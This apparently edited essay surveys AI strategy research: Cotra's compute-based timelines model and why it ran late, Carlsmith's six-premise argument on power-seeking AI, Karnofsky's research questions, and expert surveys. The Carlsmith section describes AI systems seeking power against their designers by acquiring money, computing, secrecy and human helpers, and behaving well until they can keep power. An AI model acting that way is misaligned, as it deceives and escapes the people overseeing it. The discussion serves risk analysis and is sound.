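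He first advised authors to be bold, attacking the big question directly and reaching a number even if much of the reasoning was hard to justify and the number would change. He also told them to show people rough drafts early, and to say how confident they were in each claim and why. He looked for people who could turn a vague question into structured arguments, quickly pick up subjects like growth economics, and skip details unlikely to change the approximate answer. He also wanted them to care more about informing decisions than about academic freedom. This is much more usable than Flynn's advice to "do magic", and people can practise some of it, such as making calibrated forecasts. But turning a vague question into structured arguments sounds a lot like disentanglement, which Flynn didn't know how to teach.

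### How Cotra got from brains to a date

Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer would be able to afford enough computing to train a transformative system. She measured computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as a multiplication. Her model had four parts: how many operations training would take with 2020 algorithms, how fast algorithms improve, how fast computing gets cheaper, and how much developers are willing to spend.

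The number of operations was the hardest part, since nobody had built such a system. Cotra used the human brain as a guide, and her main estimates came from this formula:

training operations = *F* × *H* × *KP*ᵅ

*F* is the number of operations the system performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to do about as much as a person does in one second. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds the system must work before it finds out whether it did well. *KP*ᵅ is the number of such stretches of work it has to learn from. That number increases with *P*, the number of adjustable parameters in the network, at a rate Cotra took from experiments on how much data larger networks need.

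For *F*, she started with a central estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. She multiplied it by ten to allow for the state of network design in 2020, which gave 10¹⁶.

To get from there to *P*, she needed to know how many operations the system would perform per parameter per second. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input. She thought a transformative system would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Her evidence was that synapses fire about 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and human reactions take about a quarter of a second. Together, these ranges give between 0.1 and 1,000 operations per parameter per second. She chose about 30, so *P* was about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly less than the number of synapses in the brain.

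The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and she considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A system that answers customers' calls can learn from each reply, but one that plans research might have to wait years to see whether a plan worked. Suppose the system has to learn from 10¹⁴ stretches of work. If each lasts ten seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 10 × 10¹⁴ = 10³¹ operations. If each lasts three years, or about 10⁸ seconds, it takes 10³⁸. Cotra's median estimates covered about the same range.

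She treated short, medium and long horizons as three separate hypotheses and added three more. The first assumed that a transformative system would need as much computation as evolution used to produce humans. The second assumed that it would need about as much as a person's brain uses from birth to adulthood. The third assumed that it would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability across the six hypotheses and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

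Getting a date from this is simpler. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose a transformative system needs 10³⁵, which is 10¹² times as many. Suppose also that spending doubles every year, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations as the year before, and better algorithms make each operation 1.3 times as useful. Developers' effective computing then grows by 2 × 1.4 × 1.3 = 3.64 times a year, and the gap closes after

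log(10¹²) / log(3.64) ≈ 21 years

or in about 2041. The table shows what happens if the assumptions change.

| Operations needed | Yearly improvement in algorithms | Yearly growth in effective computing | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³¹ | 1.3 times | 3.64 times | 2034 |
| 10³⁵ | 1.3 times | 3.64 times | 2041 |
| 10³⁸ | 1.3 times | 3.64 times | 2047 |
| 10³⁵ | 3 times | 8.4 times | 2033 |

Cotra's own median was around 2050. She used probability distributions instead of single requirements, and she limited how far algorithms could improve, which makes the date later. As Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute noted, her model also gives the date when the required computing power becomes attainable, and someone would still have to build the system.

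Dividing the question this way lets a reader who disagrees about chip prices change that number and keep the rest. *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post in which Cotra shared the work, came with a quantitative model and a tool for viewing other people's forecasts of its inputs. This was close to what Convergence Analysis had hoped somebody would build. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky called the method the best available way to make a best guess, though he pointed out that almost no expert work had gone into it, compared with decades for climate models.

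### Why the date came out too late

By 2026 there was enough data to check the inputs to Cotra's forecast. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) drew on John Crox's comparison of the forecasts with measured trends. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing. Her larger error was assuming that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the measured figure was about 3. She made a smaller error by ignoring that developers would train models for longer. Overall, effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth she had forecast.

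Cotra had taken the figure for algorithms mainly from a paper by Hernandez and Brown. They had retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computing each needed to match the performance of the 2012 model. The requirement halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra thought this was probably too fast for transformative AI, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not at a system nobody has built, so she assumed slower progress.

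Her argument was reasonable, but her adjustment went in the wrong direction. In the simplified calculation, the adjusted figure gives 2041, the unadjusted 16-month figure gives 2038, and the measured rate gives 2033, so more than half of the error was already in the paper's figure. Alexander's explanation is that matching a 2012 image model was an easy task with little room left for improvement, and that there was much more room at the frontier.

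Cotra had written that she spent the least time on this part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist soon cited that remark and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. This is only partly fair. The horizon deserved attention because her uncertainty about it could move the date by more than a decade, as the table shows. The problem was that she gave the horizon a very wide range but algorithmic progress a single value. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, said two years later that this made the model overconfident. Muehlhauser's advice to skip details that won't change the answer is sound, but an author can't follow it without first trying a wide range for every input.

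Alexander thought the method held up fairly well. Replacing one number brings the forecast very close to what people in the field believe now. Several of Cotra's other ideas also held up. For example, in July 2020 she described automating customer service by training a model on internet text, adjusting it on recorded calls, and then improving it with people's ratings of its answers. Companies later made chatbots in much the same way.

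*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees. It accepts that multiplying rough guesses often works because some of the errors cancel. If you multiply five numbers, each wrong by a factor of two, the result is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But you have to know roughly how large each number is, and Yudkowsky had argued at the time that nobody knew this for the computing a transformative system would need. The evolution estimate came mostly from counting the nervous systems of nematode worms. Alexander replied that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, so removing them barely changes the date. But absurd answers at the extremes are a reason to distrust the method's answer in the middle too.

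They also disagree about what caused recent progress. Yudkowsky had expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. The reply to Alexander counts models that spend extra computing on each answer as such a method. It also notes that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computing as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had typically used a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that the extra computing per answer soon costs more than hiring a person, so it doesn't change the long-run trend much.

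Replacing one input with the measured figure fairly tests that input, but it can't show that 10³⁵ operations, or any other requirement, was right, because nobody has yet built the system in question. Agreement with current opinion is weak evidence when the model helped form that opinion. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised the model and, according to the reply to Alexander, kept its structure but used his own estimate of the computing needed.

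| Forecast | What it dates | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Enough computing for transformative AI | About 2050 |
| Cotra's revision, 2022 | Transformative AI | About 2040 |
| Tom Davidson's extension of the model, 2023 | AGI (roughly, AI that can do any mental work people can) | 2043 |
| Davidson's model with measured trends, 2025 | AGI | 2030 |
| Range of current opinion, according to Alexander, 2026 | AGI | Late 2020s to 2040s |

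These milestones differ slightly, so the dates are only roughly comparable. In August 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly. Its original model forecast an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Like Cotra, the group estimated how much effective computing this would take, but it based its estimate on measurements of how long a coding task AI systems can complete rather than on comparisons with the brain.

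Muehlhauser had made a looser guess in 2021. He thought the period when people make the most important decisions about transformative AI, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. Nothing since has contradicted this, but the 35-year range makes it hard to contradict.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, examined whether AI systems that seek power against their designers' intentions could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He confined the argument to what he called APS systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help those plans. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

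| Premise | Probability | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
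| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith put the result at about 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system that someone built out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

The reasons behind the numbers are more useful than the total. He put a 20% chance on the second premise being false because many small specialised systems might do the work without any of them making plans. On the third, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any situation. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many of the systems that misbehave. The $1 trillion in the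 fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He expected smaller accidents to come first, so for this premise to hold, people would have to see warnings and not do enough.

The fifth premise depends on whether people can correct the problem once it is under way. Carlsmith listed what an AI system would need to gain power, including money, computing, secrecy and people to work for it, and pointed out that each could be hard to get. After a serious accident, governments might ban some kinds of system. But correction would be much harder if capabilities were growing quickly, or if careful companies had to accept weaker systems than their rivals. Some systems might also behave well for years and seek power only once they had a good chance of keeping it.

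In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. Small adjustments to the probabilities of his premises could produce a change that large. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, which would turn 40% into 46%, is enough to double the overall estimate. Few people could say why they believe 46% rather than 40%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

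The two reports are also connected, because Carlsmith based his 65% for the first premise partly on Open Philanthropy's work on timelines. If forecasters now consider such systems nearly certain by 2070, and the 65% is raised to 95%, his total rises to about 7.5%. But he also counted on up to 50 years of progress in controlling what AI systems aim for. If the systems arrive much sooner, the third premise becomes more likely too, so a reader who updates the first number has to reconsider the others.

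Carlsmith deliberately left out what anyone should do about the risk, though his premises help a little in choosing what to work on. Cutting a 40% premise by ten points reduces the total from 5.1% to 3.9%, while the same cut to the 80% premise only reduces it to 4.5%. But a funder would also need to know what each cut would cost, which the report doesn't cover.

Carlsmith's report gave other researchers separate claims to work on. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched its claims to Carlsmith's premises and added preconditions, such as a system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training. A researcher can test an existing system for this knowledge without having a view on the other premises.

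### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Some critics think this method produces low numbers almost automatically, a problem Yudkowsky called the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the more premises there are, the lower the final probability. Someone who never goes above 90% will give an argument with six premises at most a 53% chance of being right, and one with twenty premises at most 12%, whatever the argument is about.

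People also struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true. The probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise is conditional on AI systems having already done a trillion dollars of damage despite earlier warnings. That world probably has very capable systems and poor institutions, so a reader still picturing today's world will give the premise too low a probability. The conclusion can also be true when some of the premises are false, so the product of their probabilities is only a lower bound on the conclusion's probability.

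Carlsmith discussed all of these problems himself. He replied that short arguments can have the opposite problem, making it easy to overlook how many separate things have to go wrong. He also noted that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some events do need many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being feasible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, nearly the same as before.

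He admitted that this check didn't prove much, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also already knew the answer he was trying to match. A better test would give the short version to some people and the long one to others, and compare the two groups' totals.

Carlsmith also worried about a bias in the other direction, because the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were mostly already concerned about it. A commenter on the reply to Alexander suspected the opposite bias in Cotra's forecast. The commenter thought that an institution commissioning a long report tends to choose somebody who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. Carlsmith and Cotra both later revised their estimates towards more danger, which fits this suspicion but could also be a response to several years of rapid progress in AI.

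### How long does a report need to be?

In a footnote to his 2022 post, Muehlhauser claimed that one-off papers and posts of under 100 pages typically add little to strategic understanding. He thought even good ones can't be thorough enough to persuade people or support later work, though they may help with narrower tactical questions. He learned more from projects that took one to five years of full-time work. Carlsmith's report is under 100 pages, however, at 90 pages by Muehlhauser's count.

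A commenter found this claim large and slightly odd. In most fields, each paper makes a narrow contribution, and the larger picture emerges as others build on it. Publishing in small pieces also lets critics find mistakes early and lets authors see which ideas hold up to criticism before deciding whether to write anything long.

Both cited Saif Khan's papers on the computer chip supply chain as an example. Khan wrote them at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy funded. Muehlhauser said that after five papers he still couldn't tell whether they amounted to strategic progress. Around the eighth paper, about two years in, he could see that Khan had examined most of the main premises and possible objections, and that the papers together made a good but still uncertain case for particular policies. The commenter pointed out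 that many of the early papers were short, and that each was good enough for Khan to build on.

Muehlhauser conceded that progress could come in small pieces, but he thought this almost never worked when different authors built on one another's short papers. Khan had carried everything he learned from one paper into the next, including things he never wrote down. So the disagreement was mostly about whether one person or team has to do all the work, rather than how long the papers should be.

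The history of Cotra's model is evidence against Muehlhauser's view here. Davidson extended it, Crox checked his version against other people's data, and a blogger and a safety researcher found its weak points in much shorter pieces. But the commenter's approach also has a problem. Hernandez and Brown's paper was narrow and useful, but Cotra was working on a different question and had to guess how far its result applied. The authors who followed Cotra shared a model, so each could see which part they were correcting. A short paper therefore probably contributes more to strategy after someone has written the long report it builds on.

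Khan's series also has the clearest connection to policy. In October 2022, six months after Muehlhauser's post, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Khan had studied options for export controls on this same supply chain. His papers may not have caused the restrictions, since American officials had their own military reasons for wanting them. But officials could use the answers to his questions, such as which parts of the supply chain China couldn't replace, and he could find those answers in facts about existing companies and machines. It was much less clear whether cutting China off would make a catastrophe less likely or just make the race more hostile, and neither Cotra nor Carlsmith had tried to answer that.

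## The questions ranked highest in 2022 and 2023

### Karnofsky's eleven questions

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, urged researchers to take up eleven questions in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (Karnofsky 2022). One is whether it matters which country builds transformative AI first. He looked for questions where a well-argued best guess would let people do much more about AI risk, including by spending much more money. He didn't rank the eleven against one another, but he considered them the most important ones that people could act on. For each, he named a decision that an answer would change.

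| Group | Question | What an answer would change |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How hard will alignment be? | Whether to campaign for caution or help careful developers move faster |
| Alignment | Which experimental results would change people's minds about that? | Which experiments to pay for, and which results to ask forecasters about |
| Alignment | Which clearly defined research would help with the hardest parts of alignment? | Where to direct grants, fellowships and conferences |
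| Alignment | What alignment result would deserve a $1 billion prize? | Whether to launch such a prize, and for what |
| Strategy | How good or bad are the possible long-run outcomes, compared with one another? | Which risks to accept in order to reduce others |
| Strategy | How good or bad are the possible medium-run outcomes, such as one company getting there before another? | Which countries or companies to help, and whether to speed AI up or slow it down |
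| Strategy | What would a realistic best case look like? | What companies and governments could agree to aim for |
| Strategy | What should a company or government do when it is close to transformative AI? | What it should prepare now |
| Takeoff | Which early uses of AI will matter enormously? | Which industries to study and work in |
| Takeoff | Will takeoff be fast or slow? | Whether to concentrate on alignment and the leading developers, or on institutions in general |
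| Takeoff | How should longtermist funders invest? | What they hold until they spend it |

The difficulty of alignment comes first because most plans for reducing the risk involve a trade-off that depends on it. Helping a responsible country or company build advanced AI first usually speeds up AI and intensifies the race, which leaves less time for safety. Pushing for caution risks putting responsible developers behind, because they are the most likely to listen. If alignment will be very hard, the race is the greater worry, and Karnofsky thought funders could usefully spend a great deal just on persuading people of that. If it will be fairly easy, who wins matters more. If somebody showed that alignment was hopeless for deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, funders could support other ways of building AI.

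Karnofsky said he couldn't easily describe even a hypothetical experiment that would make him confident an AI system was safe. He would have counted it as progress if someone described even an unrealistic experiment, as long as optimists and pessimists agreed it would change their minds. If existing systems were too weak for the experiment, forecasters could predict its result, but someone would first have to turn the experiment into a precise question. Others, including the forecaster Nuño Sempere, later tried to write precise questions about AI.

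He asked for clearly defined research because he wanted work that addressed the hardest parts of the alignment problem and that a competent newcomer could join. In his view, some alignment research fitted normal academic work but wasn't necessarily aimed at those parts. Other research was, but even very intelligent outsiders couldn't follow it. He thought a vanishingly small share of existing work met both conditions, though he knew people who considered the share very large. The $1 billion prize would reward a result of this kind, but it would also draw people away from their existing work, so he wanted somebody to work out what deserved a prize before any funder announced one.

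The philosophical question of how to compare long-run outcomes affects the same trade-off. Suppose a plan would make a world run by misaligned AI ten percentage points less likely and a permanent dictatorship ten points more likely. Whether the plan is good depends on which outcome is worse. Karnofsky complained that people usually committed to a single ethical theory and treated any disagreement as a difference in goals. He hoped for a set of valuations that people with different values would all benefit from acting on.

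Medium-run outcomes include which country or company develops transformative AI first, and whether it arrives five years earlier or later. Davidson and Carlsmith were studying these outcomes at Open Philanthropy with a single large spreadsheet. It linked each country's chance of a decisive lead and the effects of possible interventions to the chance of various outcomes. Karnofsky thought people would be right to mock anyone who relied on it for an important decision. The team used it to find conclusions that held up under many different assumptions, and to identify assumptions important enough to investigate further, which is close to a value-of-information calculation.

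For the realistic best case, he assumed that alignment would take little effort and that everyone at the leading companies wanted what was best for the world. Even then, he found it daunting to picture the steps to a good outcome. For example, if software could be a person with interests of its own, someone would have to decide who may create such people and what voting rights they would have. Otherwise, whoever made the most copies could win elections. He wanted a plan that its supporters could announce publicly without giving others a reason to oppose them. A plan to take over the world and then govern it wisely would not meet that requirement, even if its supporters were sincere.

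The takeoff questions suit people interested in economics. Karnofsky sketched three possible speeds. In an extremely fast takeoff, a system goes from weak to able to take over the world within weeks, and a small organisation with a small lead could matter more than everybody else. In a fast one, it takes about 5–10 years to get from a world like today's to one whose economy at least doubles every year, and one country or a few companies may pull far ahead. In a slow one, people see clear signs well over a decade before any point of no return, and the major countries stay close together. A slower takeoff gives more reason to improve institutions in general, because the improvements would have time to help.

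Some narrow uses of AI might change the situation before any of this happens. If soldiers and police came to depend on robots, for instance, controlling the robots might be enough to carry out a coup.

The question about investment is the most practical of the eleven. Karnofsky described "mission hedging", or holding assets that do well in the situations where money is most useful. A funder who expects money to be most useful if AI advances quickly could buy shares that would rise if it did. An extra percentage point of annual return on $10 billion is worth over $1 billion after ten years. He also noted that longtermists' money was too exposed to cryptocurrency. Nine months later, FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of their largest donors, collapsed.

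### Working on the deployment problem

Karnofsky also wrote an appendix, *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, on how a researcher might start on each question. One of his examples is the question of how and when to build and release powerful AI when its safety and rivals' progress are both uncertain, which he and Muehlhauser call the *deployment problem*.

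He imagined running an AI company and being at least 95% confident that scaling up one of its systems would produce a "virtual scientist" affordably and within three months. The company would need at least another year to be confident of aligning it, and would have little idea whether its rivals were about to do the same thing. It could go ahead and hope for the best, ask its rivals to move slowly too, or go to its government for help. If it approached its rivals or its government, it would have to decide what to show them and what to ask for.

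To work on this, Karnofsky would write down many such scenarios, decide on the best moves in each, and look for moves that keep coming up. He had already done some of this and ended up with a simple flowchart. He noticed that stopping thieves from copying a trained system was extremely important in many of the scenarios, and also extremely difficult. This was part of the reason for an earlier post encouraging people to go into information security.

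Some invented numbers show why security matters so much here. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and going ahead after another year of safety work carries a 10% risk. If a rival builds the system during that year, though, the risk is 50%. If *q* is the chance of that, the risk from waiting is

10% × (1 − *q*) + 50% × *q* = 10% + 40% × *q*

Waiting is therefore safer as long as *q* is below 50%. If somebody steals the company's system, a rival can have it almost immediately, so poor security raises *q* and can make waiting the more dangerous choice. An agreement between companies lowers *q* if they can check on one another. A single researcher could study how such checks might work, or what a thief would need to use a stolen system.

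Karnofsky expected the exercise to turn up other useful preparations, such as rules about when AI research is too dangerous to publish. In 2022 he knew of no plausible proposal for what a company in this position should do, and of at most a handful of people trying to write one. The weakness of his method is that one person writes all the scenarios. If every scenario assumes that a few companies are in a close race, the same moves will keep coming up just because of that assumption.

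He suggested starting on several of the other questions by writing down a bad answer, explaining in detail what is wrong with it, and then writing a better one. On the difficulty of alignment, he would describe exactly what he would do if it suddenly became clear that developers could build transformative AI within a few months using existing methods. He would then estimate the chance that this plan ended in catastrophe, and ask people who disagreed to explain why. Beginners can at least start this way, because writing the bad answer doesn't take much talent, though seeing what is wrong with it may take a lot.

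### Who could do this work

Karnofsky estimated that all organisations together employed fewer than 20 people to work on these questions full time, not counting people working alone. As a major funder in a small field, he was well placed to make this estimate. He was arguing against a common belief that plenty of people were already thinking about these questions and that the field mostly needed money, influence and connections. Later that year Rethink Priorities found 229 people who seemed knowledgeable enough about longtermist AI governance to answer a survey. If both figures are roughly right, most people with informed opinions on these questions were not employed full time to investigate them.

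He also thought that a talented and dedicated generalist with no background in AI could within a year become one of the 25 people in the world with the broadest knowledge of alignment. In the appendix, Karnofsky doubted that it would take even six months of full-time work for somebody very talented with high technical ability. They would need to understand at least 90% of the important parts of what they read and have their own opinions on at least 80% of the respectable approaches.

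This was as much a result of the field's small size in early 2022 as of anything about generalists. Karnofsky meant knowledge of many approaches rather than skill at pursuing one, and he hoped the standard would rise considerably within the year. One reader thought a year was far too short, because nobody can judge ways of making AI safe without understanding how developers make it more capable. This objection is stronger for the question about experiments than for the one about investments.

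His most debatable claim was that creative people should work on known questions like these instead of looking for new crucial considerations. As far as he could tell, people had found all the most important considerations very early. The argument that the long-run future matters enormously because of how many people could live in it dates from 2003, eight years before the effective altruism movement got its name. He knew of nothing comparable from the past decade, although the people who made the early discoveries were still looking.

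He also argued that preventing a takeover by misaligned AI is a good first step towards solving almost any other problem. Even if the most important problem turned out to be the suffering of electrons, a wiser civilisation with aligned AI would be better able to deal with it. He compared this to being in mortal danger, when escaping alive is probably the right goal whatever you later decide to do with your life.

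This is a good argument for working on AI risk, but it gives less reason to think we already know how to do so. As in Bostrom's nanotechnology example, the goal can stay the same while the advice on how to reach it keeps reversing. One new point about races, for instance, could reverse the advice on whether to support a careful company. He partly allowed for this by saying that work on his questions might be a good way to find new crucial considerations, and he accepted that he couldn't rule out that searching for such considerations was more valuable.

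### The test of fit

Karnofsky expected very few people to be suited to this work, but he thought people could test their fit with little effort. He proposed a series of steps for doing so and said they could stop at any step.

First, a reader picks a question and imagines having a free day and the basic background knowledge. If they can't picture what they would do all day, they can stop. Next, they read just enough to start writing about the question. They can stop if they hate the reading, or if they keep reading without feeling any closer to starting. Then they set aside a day and see whether they do at least two hours of solid work and make a little progress. If not, they can try another couple of times before giving up.

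After that, the reader sets aside four weeks to work mostly on the question, and should do at least 60 hours of focused work in that time, or three hours a day for five days a week. If that goes well, they spend several months on a rough draft for the Effective Altruism Forum. The draft doesn't have to answer the whole question, but it should argue for at least one significant and useful point. Karnofsky expected most people to drop out before the four weeks, and Open Philanthropy was considering paying people who got that far.

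The test is much better than waiting for a recruiter to spot a rare gift, because anybody can try the early steps in their spare time. However, until readers respond to the draft, it only measures whether a person can keep working and feels they are making progress, so someone who is confidently wrong would pass all the earlier steps. Muehlhauser's advice to show rough work to people early would help.

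Another reader asked how this fit with advice to first get experience in the relevant institutions. The reply was that people can test themselves without much experience, but to do the work well they need some contact with insiders, though not necessarily several years of it. A grantmaker who wanted to support people trying the questions wrote that he had met many who liked the idea of others trying, but few who had put in substantial effort themselves.

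### Two surveys of expert opinion

ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and made AI a subject of ordinary politics within months. Two surveys published in the first half of 2023 show what people in the field thought around that time, though only one took place after the release.

Rethink Priorities ran the earlier survey in October and November 2022 and received 107 responses, a 47% response rate. Open Philanthropy commissioned it because of the lack of strategic clarity. Max Räuker and Michael Aird asked respondents how they would feel about funding going to each of the 53 intermediate goals, and which other goals they would add. They also asked for each respondent's theory of victory, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was, and when they expected transformative AI to arrive. This was close to asking people in the field Karnofsky's question about medium-run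 outcomes.

Räuker and Aird left the ratings out of their post and put them in an online folder. Readers had to ask for access and follow a policy on sharing its contents. In July 2023 Aird opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because he had changed his mind about the risks and benefits, but the sharing policy stayed in place. There may have been good reasons for this, but a ranking that people can't freely quote is more useful to the funder who commissioned it than to policymakers, whom Räuker and Aird also hoped to help. Outsiders also can't easily argue with it in public.

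The Centre for the Governance of AI published the full results of its survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Of the 92 experts invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 took the survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

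| Practice | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks of a powerful model before release | 1.9 |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit powerful models before release | 1.8 |
| Restrict who can use a powerful model, and how | 1.8 |
| Hire outside "red teams" to look for faults before release by attacking the model | 1.8 |
| Pause development if a model shows sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
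| Eventually match the information security of an intelligence agency | 1.4 |
| Treat use inside the company like release to the public | 1.0 |
| Tell a suitable government body before release | 0.9 |
| Let researchers from rival companies examine a model before release | 0.7 |
| Don't release models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Tell rival companies before release | 0.4 |

All 50 practices had a positive average score. The overall average was 1.39, and only about one response in twenty expressed disagreement. Company employees agreed more (1.54 on average) than people in civil society (1.36) or universities (1.16), which is a little surprising given that they would have to follow the practices. They seemed less keen on a few statements, such as pausing (1.4, compared with 1.9 from everyone else) and telling a government body (0.5, compared with 1.5 from academics). With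 25 respondents from companies and 13 each from universities and civil society, neither difference was statistically significant.

Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording explained some of the agreement. It is hard to oppose "extensive measures" to identify risks without knowing what the measures are or what they cost. Respondents could also support all 50 practices at once, whereas a real company has a limited budget. Agreement dropped for some of the practices with an obvious commercial cost, such as holding back a model because it is much better than everyone else's. Agreement did not drop for pausing, but each respondent could decide what counted as "sufficiently dangerous".

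Schuett and colleagues acknowledged other limits. They had mostly invited people they knew of, and they didn't ask respondents for their reasons, so a low score might mean that a practice is harmful, impossible or just unfamiliar. A quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" about adopting an enterprise risk management framework, probably because they had never heard of it.

### The objection to asking for opinions

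In December 2023, while replying to readers of *What I Would Do If I Were Working On AI Governance*, johnswentworth (2023) argued that work on intermediate goals shouldn't consist of surveys at all. He thought a researcher should start from the aim of avoiding a catastrophe, reason backwards to what would have to happen, find out which options exist, and try hard to find flaws in each idea. The aim would be to discover goals and obstacles that nobody had noticed, which asking people to rate a list doesn't do.

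He is right that a survey can't show that a goal is good. People usually trust a majority because individual mistakes cancel out. If each of 107 respondents has a 55% chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 85% of the time. But people in a small field read the same reports. If roughly a third of the respondents took their view from each of three reports, and each report had a 55% chance of being right, the majority would be right only 57% of the time. And if the respondents judged independently but each had only a 45% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong about 85% of the time. The field gets too little feedback for anyone to be sure which of these cases applies.

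Surveys still have other uses. Rethink Priorities hoped its survey would broaden the range of options people consider and help direct further research. If experts split evenly on an expensive goal, that is a good reason to study it. A questionnaire can also find such disagreements much faster than the long conversations Muehlhauser had relied on; the median respondent to the GovAI survey took 11 minutes.

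Published agreement can also change what people do, as johnswentworth accepted. If an AI company's managers know that 98% of surveyed experts want outside audits, and that regulators have seen the same figure, it becomes harder for the company to refuse them. Schuett and colleagues wanted their results to help turn good practice into formal standards and then law. For that purpose, it matters that experts agree and that everyone knows it, but also that they are right.

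### Other selections from 2023

Stein-Perlman ranked finished research instead of questions. In *My favorite AI governance research this year so far* (2023), published by AI Impacts, he chose seven pieces and named the question that most of them addressed.

Four of them addressed questions he considered extremely important, and two of those papers were the surveys. The third, by Toby Shevlane and others at DeepMind, was about testing models for dangerous capabilities, so that developers can tell whether a system is safe and show this to outsiders. The fourth, by Yonadav Shavit, was about how governments could check that nobody was breaking rules on training large models. Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, that developers keep records proving how they trained it, and that inspectors track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.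 This divided a large political problem into narrow technical ones, such as how to prove that a given training run produced a given model.

Another choice was Davidson's report on takeoff, which directly addresses one of Karnofsky's questions. Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of mental work, measured by its economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of it. He estimated that this would require about 10,000 times as much effective computing, and his model's median estimate was three years. The remaining two choices were a series of 97 interviews with AI researchers about their attitudes to risk and a literature review by Maas.

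According to Stein-Perlman, most of the best pieces directly tackled a very important question, and he would have been enthusiastic about most of them as proposals. If that is generally true, funders can learn a lot about a project's value from its topic alone. But he noted that he tends to read research he expects to like and that he hadn't read some of his choices closely. He also called three different questions "perhaps the most important" in AI strategy, so his selection is only a rough ranking.

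He valued the paper on testing and the GovAI survey, and perhaps the one on chips, mainly for preparing the way for useful action rather than for adding to knowledge. Employers seem to have wanted the same thing. *Some talent needs in AI governance*, based on Clarke's interviews with people who were hiring, reported that GovAI especially wanted researchers who could write concrete proposals for governments and AI companies, and that very few people could. There was also a shortage of technical researchers who could answer questions that nobody had yet defined clearly. Flynn had reported much the same shortage six years earlier.

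In *Memo on some neglected topics*, Finnveden (2023) instead asked which problems would still matter if people managed to align AI, or would matter for other reasons. A commenter on Karnofsky's list had suggested adding a similar question, about how good the future would be if alignment succeeded. Finnveden named five topics: whether AI systems matter morally, how to make them cooperative, how governments could keep up with explosive growth, how AI might derail human deliberation (through very powerful persuasion, for example), and what a good outcome would look like.

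He thought these topics were about as important as alignment and more neglected, but probably harder to make progress on. He thought it reasonable to think that failures of human deliberation put at least 10% of the value of the future at stake, and estimated that effective altruists had spent less than ten years of full-time work on the problem. Because so little had been done, he thought more work would be valuable mostly for finding out whether progress was possible. He found the objection that aligned AI could solve these problems later good but not decisive, since harmful persuasion might arrive before AI that could help people resist it.

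When a junior researcher asked how to make sure that work on these topics changed anything, Finnveden promised more concrete suggestions. Finnveden then published *Non-alignment project ideas for making transformative AI go well* (2024), which lists projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI arrived within about ten years.

### Where the lists agree and differ

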